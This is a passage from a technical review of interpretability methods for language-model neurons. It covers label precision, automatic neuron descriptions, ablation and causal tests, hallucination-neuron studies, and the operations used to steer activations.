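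In general, if the neuron fires on a share $h$ of the texts with the attribute and a share $f$ of the others, and a share $\pi$ of all texts have the attribute, then

$$P(\text{attribute} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With $h$ at 90% and $f$ at 1%, the answer depends heavily on how common the attribute is:

| Texts with the attribute | Attribute present when the neuron fires |
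|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% |

A set of contrast pairs corresponds to the first row, so the neuron looks almost perfect on them. AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is 0.945 in every row if firing counts as 1 and not firing as 0.

In the third row, a behaviour-controlling edit applied whenever the neuron fires would affect more texts without the attribute than with it. To raise the share of affected texts that have the attribute from 48% to 90%, the neuron would have to fire on only 0.1% of texts without it. An investigator would have to test about 3,000 texts without the attribute, and find that the neuron fires on none of them, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

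Both shares also depend on the threshold for counting an activation as firing. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) simulates a neuron that fires on 5% of all inputs and an attribute present in 0.1% of them. The neuron fired on 90% of the inputs with the attribute, but only 1.8% of its firings were on those inputs. This second share could not have exceeded 2%, because firings were 50 times as common as the attribute. A stricter threshold might raise it, but the neuron would then miss more of the inputs with the attribute. It is best to report both shares at several thresholds.

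It is also best to describe the two shares in words, because the terms for them vary. Yan and colleagues follow the usual convention and call the first share recall and the second precision. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by the same three researchers, swaps the two terms.

That paper also tests which scores can detect a bad label. Oikarinen and colleagues corrupted the annotations that record where a concept is present, either by deleting half of them at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or by adding spurious ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where the concept is present and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these happens).

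AUROC and the mean difference failed. AUROC can fail when the attribute is rare. If a neuron fires on exactly the 100 texts out of 10,000 that have the attribute, deleting half the annotations reduces its F1 score from 1 to 0.67 but its AUROC only from 1 to 0.997, because the 50 mislabelled texts are far outnumbered by the 9,900 correct negatives. AUROC can still be useful for ranking neurons against one fixed set of annotations, but it is a poor way to choose between a broad label and a narrow one.

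### Descriptions written by a model

Reading texts for hundreds of thousands of neurons would take a person years, so researchers have used language models to do it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (OpenAI, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

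Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce improved on this method in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* and labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each neuron, they collected the texts with the most positive activations and, separately, those with the most negative. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini generated 25 descriptions for each sign, using 10 to 20 texts at a time. A second model, the simulator, used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token of other texts. Each description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, and the highest-scoring description became the label. Labelling all the neurons cost about $21,000.

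Proposing many descriptions matters because a plausible one can be wrong. For one neuron in the last layer, the first version of the system suggested "mentions of stability, reliability", among other things, which scored 0.08. The best of five suggestions was a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron apparently responds to the letters, not the idea of stability.

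Choi and colleagues compared the automatic labels with a human expert's on 100 random neurons. The average correlation score was 0.61 for the automatic labels and 0.55 for the expert's. The comparison favoured the automatic labels in two ways. The system chose the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron, while the expert, one of the paper's authors, wrote about three. The simulator had also been trained on descriptions written by a similar system. With an untuned Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the simulator, the automatic labels scored 0.38 and the expert's 0.34. On this measure, the automatic labels are at least as good as those of an expert who spends a few minutes on each neuron, but even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activation.

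These scores are weak evidence of how often a label is right when the neuron fires. Each score comes from the 20 texts with the strongest activations plus five random texts, which Choi and colleagues included to penalise broad descriptions. Suppose a French neuron is labelled "European languages other than English", and 2% of random texts are in Spanish, German or Italian. The chance that at least one of the five random texts is in one of these languages is only about 10%, so being too broad usually doesn't lower the label's score. Scores based on this kind of sample failed the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. Choi and colleagues themselves found neurons with labels about the Bible that also fired on unrelated texts, and they call for a score that measures precision.

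Ait Hou and Hwa describe an extreme case in a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2. One feature is automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but it was active on 47.5% of their inputs, including words such as "foot", "church" and "cell".

The Transluce labels have another limitation for context neurons. The web page excerpts were only 65 tokens long, and the chats had room for about as many tokens after a standard opening. If a neuron responds to something the user said 500 tokens earlier, the excerpt would not include it, and the label would describe whatever was nearby.

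### Shared words and separate meanings

If the top texts fall into several groups, the neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond to a word that the groups share. Ait Hou and Hwa distinguished these possibilities with four kinds of sentence pair, covering every combination of same or different word and same or different meaning. They used 407 ambiguous words, such as "bank", from text in which people had labelled the meaning of each word.

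Among pairs of inputs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons, about 57% shared a word form. The researchers deliberately chose ambiguous words, so this figure does not show how many polysemantic neurons are misclassified. After they corrected GPT-2's polysemanticity scores for word form, most of the flagged neurons still counted as polysemantic, but 6.5% in layer 6 and an average of 10.4% across layers did not. These percentages may be too low, because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word-form neurons for each word. The influence of word form fell with depth in GPT-2, so it should be a smaller problem for neurons in later layers.

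The same design works for attributes. To check a neuron labelled "the user is blind", an investigator can compare "I'm blind" with "I'm running a blind trial", which keeps the word, and with "I can't see", which keeps the meaning. A neuron that fires on the first two but not the third responds to the word rather than the meaning.

A single label for a neuron with several meanings is bound to be vague or incomplete. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a long description of the texts that most strongly activated a neuron, then split it into separate conditions. They used a clustering algorithm to group conditions with similar meanings. Each group received its own description, which GPT-4o revised up to five times based on its score. Revision raised the scores by about 0.05 to 0.10. On average, they found 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the tested layers of Llama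 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

These counts probably overstate how many unrelated things a neuron responds to, because the method groups sentences written by GPT-4o rather than the texts themselves. One Llama neuron has three "meanings": the token "Rolla", names of towns known for particular institutions, and names of towns anywhere. Rolla is a university town in Missouri, so each meaning is included in the next. The method that Choi and colleagues developed gave the same neuron a single label, which may well be more accurate. That label describes the neuron as responding to US cities, often near the name of a university, with Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla among the examples.

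Liu and colleagues also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may have more meanings than most neurons. They compared their method numerically only with a version of it without the revisions, so the comparison doesn't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one.

### Whether a label holds on other data

A label can be accurate on one collection of texts and wrong on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) showed this for coordinates of an early language model's final hidden state, which are not MLP neurons. The texts that activated coordinate 221 most strongly looked like song titles in one dataset and like events with dates in another. Across four datasets, a coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these differences partly to the datasets, each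 of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

They also found that random directions seemed just as meaningful as individual coordinates. If the top texts for almost any direction appear to share a theme, finding a theme is not evidence that a neuron is special. A useful control is to label some random directions the same way, mix them with the selected neurons, and check whether the selected neurons' labels score higher on fresh text.

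Yan and colleagues worked out how much data a label needs. Suppose an investigator chooses the best of $L$ candidate labels using $n$ texts, and a share $\rho$ of the texts have the attribute. With probability $1-\delta$, the measured scores of all the candidates are within $r$ of their true values, where

$$r_{\text{accuracy}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad r_{\text{AUROC}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2L/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

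With 1,000 candidate neurons, 10,000 texts and 95% confidence, the margin for accuracy is 0.02. For an attribute that appears in 0.1% of the texts, the margin for AUROC is 0.73, which is too wide to guarantee much. Accuracy is easy to estimate but useless for such a rare attribute, because a neuron that never fires is 99.9% accurate.

Yan and colleagues measured how stable neuron labels are by drawing 100 new samples from one dataset, with replacement, and labelling each neuron again on every sample. They tested two labelling methods on three image models. On average, a neuron's most frequent label came up in 28% to 91% of the samples, depending on the method and the model. They propose reporting a set of likely labels instead of one, and prove a lower bound on the chance that this set contains the right label. The proof assumes that the right label is among the candidates and beats the others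 by a fixed margin.

Language models may give different figures. Resampling also can't reveal a flaw present throughout the dataset. Yan and colleagues warn of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy lungs but responds to one hospital's markings. If every cloudy X-ray in the dataset came from that hospital, the wrong label would be stable across resamples, and only X-rays from another hospital would expose the error.

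### A checklist for labels

Before relying on a label, an investigator should check the following.

- The full activation range. Sort the neuron's activations into bands, from the strongest to those near zero, and read a random sample from each. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution scores often had activations below the top range that their labels describe.
- Both signs. One neuron in the Transluce set has its highest activations on phrases such as "east coast" and its most negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Portland and Puget Sound. Setting it to zero would affect both.
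- New datasets. Test the label on at least one source that played no part in choosing or labelling the neuron, and keep the attribute about as rare as it will be in use. For a neuron found in clinical notes, chatbot conversations would be a good choice.
- Paraphrases. Express the attribute in words that the original examples did not contain, such as "I fast during Ramadan" for "I'm Muslim". Include texts that use the original words about someone other than the user.
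- Other languages. Translate texts with and without the attribute. If the neuron separates them only in English, narrow the label to English text and look for other neurons that respond to the attribute in the other languages.

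## Testing whether the selected neurons cause the behaviour

A neuron can have an accurate label and still not affect what the model writes. To test whether it does, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare the output with the unmodified model's. They also need to change other neurons for comparison, because changing almost any group of neurons alters the output a little.

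### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Suppose a model gives more cautious career advice to users who mention that they are Muslim, and a selector has picked 50 neurons that might be responsible. The neurons are necessary if the extra caution disappears when the investigator replaces their activations with those from a prompt that doesn't mention religion. They are sufficient if the advice becomes cautious when the investigator runs the model on the prompt that doesn't mention religion and copies in their activations from the Muslim user's prompt. They are specific if making the same changes to other neurons doesn't have these effects.

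A group of neurons can have one of these properties without another. If two groups of neurons can each make the advice cautious, both groups are sufficient but neither is necessary. If disturbing any 50 neurons in the middle layers makes the model cautious, the selected 50 are sufficient but not specific.

Testing for specificity requires a matched random control, which applies the same change to 50 randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. The reported result should be the difference between the effect of changing the selected neurons and the effect of changing the random ones. One random set is not enough, because some random sets have large effects by chance. If the selected neurons were no better than random ones, they would still have a larger effect than all $K$ random sets with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 5% for 19 sets.

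Random neurons matched to the selected ones by number and layer may still be an unfair control. Selected neurons often have large activations, so zeroing them changes the residual stream more than zeroing typical neurons does. A stricter control would use random neurons whose average contribution, $|a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert$, is similar to that of the selected neurons.

The test also needs prompts that were not used to choose the neurons or the strength of the change. An investigator who tries six strengths, for example, should pick the best on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another.

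### What to replace the activation with

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. The choice of value can determine the result. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 5 on French text and 1 on English text, and an investigator ablates it on a French passage.

| Ablation | New activation | Effect on the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Outside the neuron's normal range |
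| Mean over French texts | 5 | Unchanged |
| Mean over English texts | 1 | Indicates English |
| Mean over an equal mix | 3 | Between the two values, and never occurs naturally |
| Resampling from an equal mix | 5 or 1 | Indicates French half the time and English half the time |

Zero has no special meaning for this neuron. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends replacing an activation with its mean over a set of reference texts (mean ablation) or with its value on another randomly chosen input (resampling), because both keep the model closer to its usual activations. Both methods remove only the information that varies across the reference texts, so a mean over French texts leaves the French signal intact. An investigator who used it would wrongly conclude that the neuron doesn't matter.

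Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which ablation can damage a model's predictions. Deletion removes information that the model needs. Spoofing inserts false information, as when the French neuron indicates English in the middle of a French passage. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage:

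$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a_j = a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M(x;\, a_j = a)$ is its prediction with the activation fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. There is no formula for $a^*$, so gradient descent estimates it, starting from the mean.

Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received an object. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual methods therefore came from spoofing, not lost information. The components were attention heads and whole MLPs, so the percentages may differ for single neurons.

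The best constant is the right choice for measuring how much a model relies on a neuron's information. But an investigator who wants to control behaviour needs to know what happens when the neuron takes a particular value, and so should test the value that the final method will use.

### Activations that never occur in normal use

A common objection to all these experiments is that they put the model into states that never occurred in training, so its behaviour in them may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that replacing single activations can produce such states even when every replacement value comes from real text.

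Suppose two neurons' joint activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Replacing the second activation in (1, 0) with the one from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Suppose also that a later neuron fires only when the two activations add up to more than 1.5. It never fires on normal text, because the largest possible sum within the circle is 1.41. It does fire at (1, 1), so the investigator may credit the neuron whose activation was replaced with an effect it never has on normal text.

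Grant and colleagues proved that replacing coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal region, for almost any shape of that region except a box aligned with the axes. They also found that three common intervention methods moved language models' activations away from their normal distribution. Many of these shifts may be harmless, because changes in those directions can have no effect on later layers.

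Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, offer several replies to the objection that the intervention may simply damage the model. If the investigator makes the same intervention on selected and random units, any damage it causes should appear in both and cancel when one effect is subtracted from the other. If the model gains the intended behaviour and still performs well on other tasks, the result can't simply be due to a broken model.

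These replies are good but incomplete. The damage cancels only if both changes are equally large, so the size of the contributions matters. A hidden pathway like the one in the example could also depend on the selected neurons alone, and then no random control would reveal it. How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone explaining why a model treats Muslim users differently needs to find the mechanism the model normally uses, while someone who only wants to stop the different treatment could accept an intervention that works through another mechanism, if it is reliable and has few side effects.

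### Direct and indirect effects of a German neuron

A neuron's output vector stays in the residual stream and contributes directly to the final token scores. Later attention and MLP layers also read the stream, so changing the neuron changes what they add. If $\Delta a_j$ is the change in the neuron's activation, the change in the final stream is

$$\Delta r_{\text{final}} = \Delta a_j\, v_j + \sum_c \Delta o_c$$

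where $o_c$ is the output of later component $c$. The first term produces the neuron's direct effect, and the sum produces its indirect effect.

In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a German context neuron in Pythia 70M, neuron 669 in layer 3. On its own, the neuron distinguishes German from English parliamentary text with an F1 score of 0.97. When they fixed its activation at its average on English text, the model's prediction error on German text increased by more than 10%.

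To isolate the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the outputs of all later components. They then ablated the neuron and ran the model again, pasting in the saved outputs so that those components could not react to the ablation. To isolate the indirect effect, they saved the later components' outputs from a run with the neuron ablated and pasted them into a run with the neuron intact. The two increases in error need not add up exactly to the total, because error is not a linear function of the stream.

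Both effects were large. The direct effect occurs because the neuron's output vector raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones. The indirect effect involves neurons in later layers that detect and continue frequent German sequences, but only when the German neuron is active. On 189 three-token sequences, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the prediction error, mainly through its effect on later layers. Quirke and colleagues had chosen these sequences because the indirect effect on them was large, so the result does not show how much of the model's German prediction relies on this mechanism.

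Neurons that track a user's religion or age would probably affect the output mostly indirectly, because these traits make few words more likely at every position in a text. Lists of the tokens that such a neuron promotes would therefore be of little use for identifying its role.

The training history of the German neuron shows that a model can contain a signal before it makes much use of it. The Pythia developers published snapshots of the model taken throughout training. The neuron had an F1 score of 0.9 by snapshot 13, but ablating it increased the error on German text by only 0.4% at snapshot 20, compared with over 10% at snapshot 100.

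Quirke and colleagues also found 229 neurons that had an F1 score of at least 0.85 for detecting German at some point in training. Ablating them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect. Many had been accurate only briefly, early in training, and this method can't detect a signal that several neurons share.

### Why a real contributor can look idle

When other neurons duplicate a neuron's effect, ablating that neuron alone does not reveal its contribution, so an investigator should also ablate groups of neurons of increasing size.

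With compensation, by contrast, the rest of the model behaves differently after the ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar compensation after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes. The compensation was usually incomplete, varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

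Rushing and Nanda identify two mechanisms. One is the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 towards the correct answer, of which one head supplies 2, and a component of 8 in other directions. Its length is 10, so normalisation reduces the useful component to 0.6. Without the head, the useful component is 4 and the length is 8.94, so the normalised component is 0.447. If the divisor had stayed at 10, it would have been 0.4, so the normalisation makes up for about a quarter of the loss.

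In the other mechanism, a few later neurons normally cancel part of the head's output, and they have less to cancel when the head is missing. The late-layer neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found, which subtract the direction they detect, could work this way.

Investigators can detect compensation by comparing a neuron's direct effect with its total effect. If ablating the neuron lowers the correct answer's score by 2 when later layers are frozen, but by only 0.5 when they can recompute, the later layers have made up for the other 1.5. Both studies removed attention heads or layers, so they do not show how strongly a model compensates for the loss of a single MLP neuron.

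Compensation complicates control as well as measurement. A neuron may contribute to a behaviour and still be a poor target, because the model restores the behaviour after the neuron is changed.

### Auditing the selectors

Eswar and colleagues used ablation to test selectors rather than individual neurons. They use "neurons" to mean rows of weight matrices, including the matrices in attention. Zeroing a row of an MLP's gate or input matrix silences one neuron as this report defines it, but zeroing a row of the output matrix removes one coordinate of the MLP's whole output.

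Each selector ranked all the rows by importance. The researchers then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30%, which should do little harm, and, in a separate test, the highest-ranked 30%, which should do a lot. They measured harm by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B and the correlation between each selector's rankings from 8 texts and from 128.

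| Selector | Correlation between rankings | Perplexity without the lowest 30% | Perplexity without the highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| The last two combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |

Ranking rows by mean activation gave nearly the same order for both samples, but removing the rows ranked least important raised the model's perplexity to 139,874. That is worse than giving every token in its vocabulary of roughly 128,000 equal probability. A stable ranking is therefore no evidence that a selector has found the units that matter.

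The attribution methods did much better, although a perplexity of 66 still indicates serious damage. But zeroing random rows, with the same number in each layer as LRP's lowest-ranked rows, gave a perplexity of 459, better than LRP's own 830. On this part of the test, LRP's advantage over mean activation seems to come from choosing the right layers rather than the right rows. For integrated gradients, the same control gave 1,301, compared with 97.8 for the method's own rows, so its choice of rows clearly mattered.

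The audit's overall score is the second perplexity minus the first, which is misleading when the perplexities are this large. Mean activation scores 790,875, more than half the score for integrated gradients. The ratio of the second perplexity to the first is more informative. It is about 7 for mean activation and about 14,000 for integrated gradients.

The audit's activation-based selector ranked rows by the average size of their output on ordinary text, so its poor result doesn't rule out selectors that compare outputs on texts with and without an attribute. The audit also ranked rows from all matrices together, although their outputs may have very different scales. In a second experiment, zeroing rows that LRP linked to compliance made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refuse 93% of requests about crime, compared with 26% for random rows from the same layers. Zeroing rows chosen by integrated gradients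 also increased refusals, although the set of rows was largely different.

### Hallucination neurons in two studies

Hallucinations are fluent but false answers, not a context in the same sense as French. Still, the two main studies of hallucination neurons show how much a causal conclusion depends on the design of the test.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six models general knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. For every neuron, they measured its share of the MLP's output at the words that gave the answer:

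$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{|a_j|\,\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert}$$

This score includes the length of the output vector but ignores the sign of the activation. A sparse classifier then picked the neurons that best predicted false answers. It kept fewer than 0.1% of each model's neurons, and about nine in Llama 3.1 8B.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to medical questions. It mainly measures the gate's output, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)$, not the full activation, but using CETT instead made almost no difference to detection.

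| | Gao and colleagues | Vankadaru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six, with 4 to 70 billion parameters | Four, with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Location of neurons | All layers | One layer per model |
| Detection | 70% to 84% accuracy on TriviaQA | AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 |
| Detection with random neurons | 56% to 68% accuracy with equally many neurons | As good as selected ones from about 300 neurons |
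| Behaviour tested | Compliance with false or harmful prompts | Correctness of medical answers |
| Intervention compared with | The same model at other strengths | Random neurons |
| Conclusion | The neurons control over-compliance | The neurons do not reliably control hallucination |

To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, believed misleading passages, abandoned correct answers when challenged, and followed harmful instructions. All four behaviours generally became more common as the factor increased. Exceptions included Gemma 3 4B, which at first gave in to challenges more often and then less often. The researchers suggest that strong amplification may push the model outside its normal range.

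If so, some of the general increase might have the same cause, since a disturbed model may also be worse at refusing. Tripling the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a control for detection, but for their interventions they compared only different strengths of the same change.

Vankadaru and colleagues compared interventions on selected and random neurons. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. This suggests that any average advantage of the selected neurons is below 0.01, but it does not rule out a smaller one. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage, though some individual comparisons involved fewer than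 50 false answers, too few to detect a modest effect. Stronger changes did not reliably make answers more or less correct.

Their detection results are also weaker than they appear, because the researchers pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron 7B, for example, answered 74% of the questions in one exam dataset incorrectly, but only 5% of those in a set generated from research abstracts. A detector could therefore score well by recognising which dataset a question came from. Based on the published counts, a detector that did only this would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron and 0.76 for PMC-LLaMA 7B, while the actual probes reached 0.80 and 0.77. When the researchers trained and tested detectors on a single exam dataset, the scores for these two models were only 0.58 to 0.61.

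For these models, the selected neurons may mainly distinguish exam questions from research questions. That would explain why a few hundred random neurons work equally well, and why changing the selected ones doesn't correct any answers. The problem is smaller for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where recognising the dataset alone would score 0.67 and the probe scored 0.86. Its detectors also scored 0.79 to 0.97 within single datasets, so the failed intervention on this model is better evidence that information can be read from neurons without those neurons controlling the behaviour.

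The two studies do not contradict each other. A model can become more or less compliant without learning anything new, but it needs knowledge to answer a medical question correctly. A neuron might activate when the model doesn't know which drug to recommend, and so be an excellent detector of false answers, but setting it to zero would only remove that signal and wouldn't give the model the name of the drug.

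The interventions also differed, with one study changing neurons across the whole network and the other changing a single layer. Changing only one layer leaves more opportunity for other layers to perform the same function or compensate for the change. Gao and colleagues say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, and this time tested factual accuracy. Detection worked again, with an AUROC of 0.811 for Gemma on TriviaQA. Setting Gemma's nine selected neurons to zero should have raised accuracy if they caused hallucinations, but accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Doubling their activations also reduced accuracy slightly, to 49.0%.

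Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the altered model with the unmodified one. To support the claim, they would have to compare the selected neurons with random ones directly. Altering the selected neurons reduced accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, to 47.2%, while altering random neurons from the same layers reduced it by 1.4 points, to 48.2%, a difference of five questions in 500. In MedGemma, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% when the selected neurons were altered and rose to 50.4% when random ones were altered.

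They also checked whether the selected neurons were the only good candidates. Across three datasets, 19 of Gemma's 22 selected neurons correlated above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. Repeating the selection on resampled data gave sets with an average overlap of only 45% to 69%. As with sparse probing, the near-duplicates the classifier leaves out would stay active during an intervention.

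### Do language neurons improve performance in a language?

Even if ablating French neurons damages a model's French, changing those neurons may not improve it. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language neurons could help Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B apply skills learned in English to other languages. They trained the models on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to answer questions about a passage. They then tested the first task in Vietnamese, Hindi and Urdu, and the second in Vietnamese, Hindi and Chinese.

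The researchers replaced the activations of the target language's neurons with the mean, the 90th percentile, the 10th percentile or zero. On the sentence task, the largest gains were below one percentage point. On the other task, results varied widely. Using the mean reduced Llama's share of exactly correct Chinese answers from 56% to 10% when LAPE chose the neurons, but raised it to 61% when a different selector chose them.

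Fine-tuning the language neurons did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. Mondal and colleagues suggest that language neurons also have other functions that the tasks depend on, so overwriting them destroys useful information. Another possible reason is that a Hindi question already activates the Hindi neurons, so strengthening the signal would add no new information and wouldn't supply the skills the model lacks in Hindi.

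They also argue that setting a neuron to zero doesn't truly turn it off, because zeroing language neurons increased perplexity without a matching fall in task performance. This fits their results on the sentence task, where scores usually changed by less than two points, but not all their results on question answering. Zeroing the LAPE neurons reduced the share of exactly correct answers to questions from 56% to 33% for Chinese in Llama, and from 39% to 13% for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo.

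The negative result may apply only to neurons that are exclusive to one language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move the model's internal representations between language-specific regions and a region that languages share, and reports that these neurons are essential for reasoning. Many of them are not specific to one language, so LAPE would tend to miss them. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) also focuses on neurons that languages share, and uses the overlap to choose a bridge language for the task.

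## Changing activations and what it achieved

Researchers usually test whether neurons cause a behaviour by removing their signal. To control the behaviour, they usually change the neurons' activations to new values, and they have to choose how to do this and how large a change to make. Five studies from 2026 changed activations to alter how models handle race, gender, religion or the tone of a conversation. Zeroing neurons had small or erratic effects, while larger changes to activations altered outputs more but revealed less about what the neurons normally do.

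### The operations

Changing a neuron's activation from $a$ to $b$ shifts the MLP's output by $(b-a)\,v_j$, where $v_j$ is the neuron's output vector. The table shows $b-a$ for each operation at starting activations of 2 and −2.

| Operation | New activation | Shift from 2 | Shift from −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Clamping at 3 | 3 | +1 | +5 |
| Scaling by 2 | $2a$ | +2 | −2 |
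| Adding 3 | $a + 3$ | +3 | +3 |
| Sign-flipping with factor 5 | $-5\lvert a\rvert$ | −12 | −8 |

The direction in which zeroing or scaling a neuron's activation pushes the output depends on the activation's sign. Doubling the activations of a group of neurons to strengthen a signal will therefore push any neurons with negative activations the wrong way.

Hu and colleagues used sign-flipping on race neurons. It multiplies positive activations by a negative factor, such as −5, and negative activations by 5, so the result is always negative.

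Adding a constant is the only operation that shifts the MLP's output by an amount that doesn't depend on the neuron's activation. If the investigator adds 3 at every token, the output shifts by $3v_j$ everywhere, whether or not the neuron would have fired. The neuron's gate and input vectors don't affect this shift. The intervention is the same as adding a fixed direction to the residual stream, so its success is evidence about $v_j$ but not about when the neuron normally fires.

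Editing the weights makes a change permanent. Doubling or zeroing $v_j$ has the same effect as doubling or zeroing the activation. The edited model needs no extra code, but the change applies to every user and every prompt. A program that changes activations while the model runs can leave most prompts unaffected.

### Leverage is not the same as a normal role

Flipping the sign of a neuron's activation removes its contribution to the output and adds one in the opposite direction. If the activation is 2, zeroing it subtracts $2v_j$ from the output, which is all the neuron had contributed. Changing it to −10 subtracts $12v_j$, six times as much.

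Suppose a model's logit for answer A is 3 higher than its logit for answer B, and each unit of $v_j$ adds 0.5 to this difference. With an activation of 2, the neuron contributes 1 of the 3 logits. Setting the activation to zero leaves a difference of 2, so the model still answers A. Setting it to −10 lowers the difference by 6, to −3, and the model answers B. The neuron can therefore change the answer, although most of the original difference came from elsewhere.

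Changing a neuron's activation can change the model's answer even if the neuron was opposing that answer. With an activation of −2, the same neuron lowers the preference for A by 1. Multiplying the activation by 5 lowers the preference by another 4, from 3 to −1, and the model switches to B. This switch does not mean the neuron had caused the model to answer A.

### Choosing the strength

Multiplying by 5 raises an activation of 0.1 only slightly, to 0.5, but raises an activation of 6 to 30. One way to avoid such large changes is to set the activation to a value within the neuron's normal range, such as its 90th percentile on a reference text, as Mondal and colleagues did for language neurons.

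Another is to measure the change against the residual stream. Chawla and Dhiman added

$$\Delta a_j = d\,\frac{m}{\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

to one neuron's activation. Here $m$ is the median length of the stream after the neuron's layer, and $d$ is the dose. If $m$ is 20 and the output vector has length 0.5, a dose of 0.3 adds 12 to the activation and a vector of length 6 to the stream. If this vector is perpendicular to the stream, the stream becomes only about 4% longer but turns by about 17 degrees. Two neurons at the same dose move the stream equally far, which makes comparisons with random neurons fairer.

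When several neurons are changed at once, their shifts add up as vectors. Ten shifts of length 1 produce a total shift of length 10 if they all point the same way, but only about 3.2 if they are perpendicular to each other. Neurons selected for matching the same probe may point in similar directions, so changing them could move the residual stream further than changing randomly chosen neurons, even if the individual shifts are equally large.

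Researchers were comparing zeroing with shifting by 2021, when Antverg and Belinkov tested both on the coordinates of word representations. Their shift moved each selected coordinate $h_j$ from its average for one grammatical value, $q_j(z)$, towards its average for another, $q_j(z')$:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\,\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

The multiplier $\alpha_j$ was larger for higher-ranked coordinates. Shifting was better than zeroing at making the model predict the same word in a different form, such as a singular instead of a plural. If a coordinate averages 4 for plurals and −2 for singulars, setting it to zero removes evidence of a plural without providing much evidence of a singular.

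### Race cues in clinical notes

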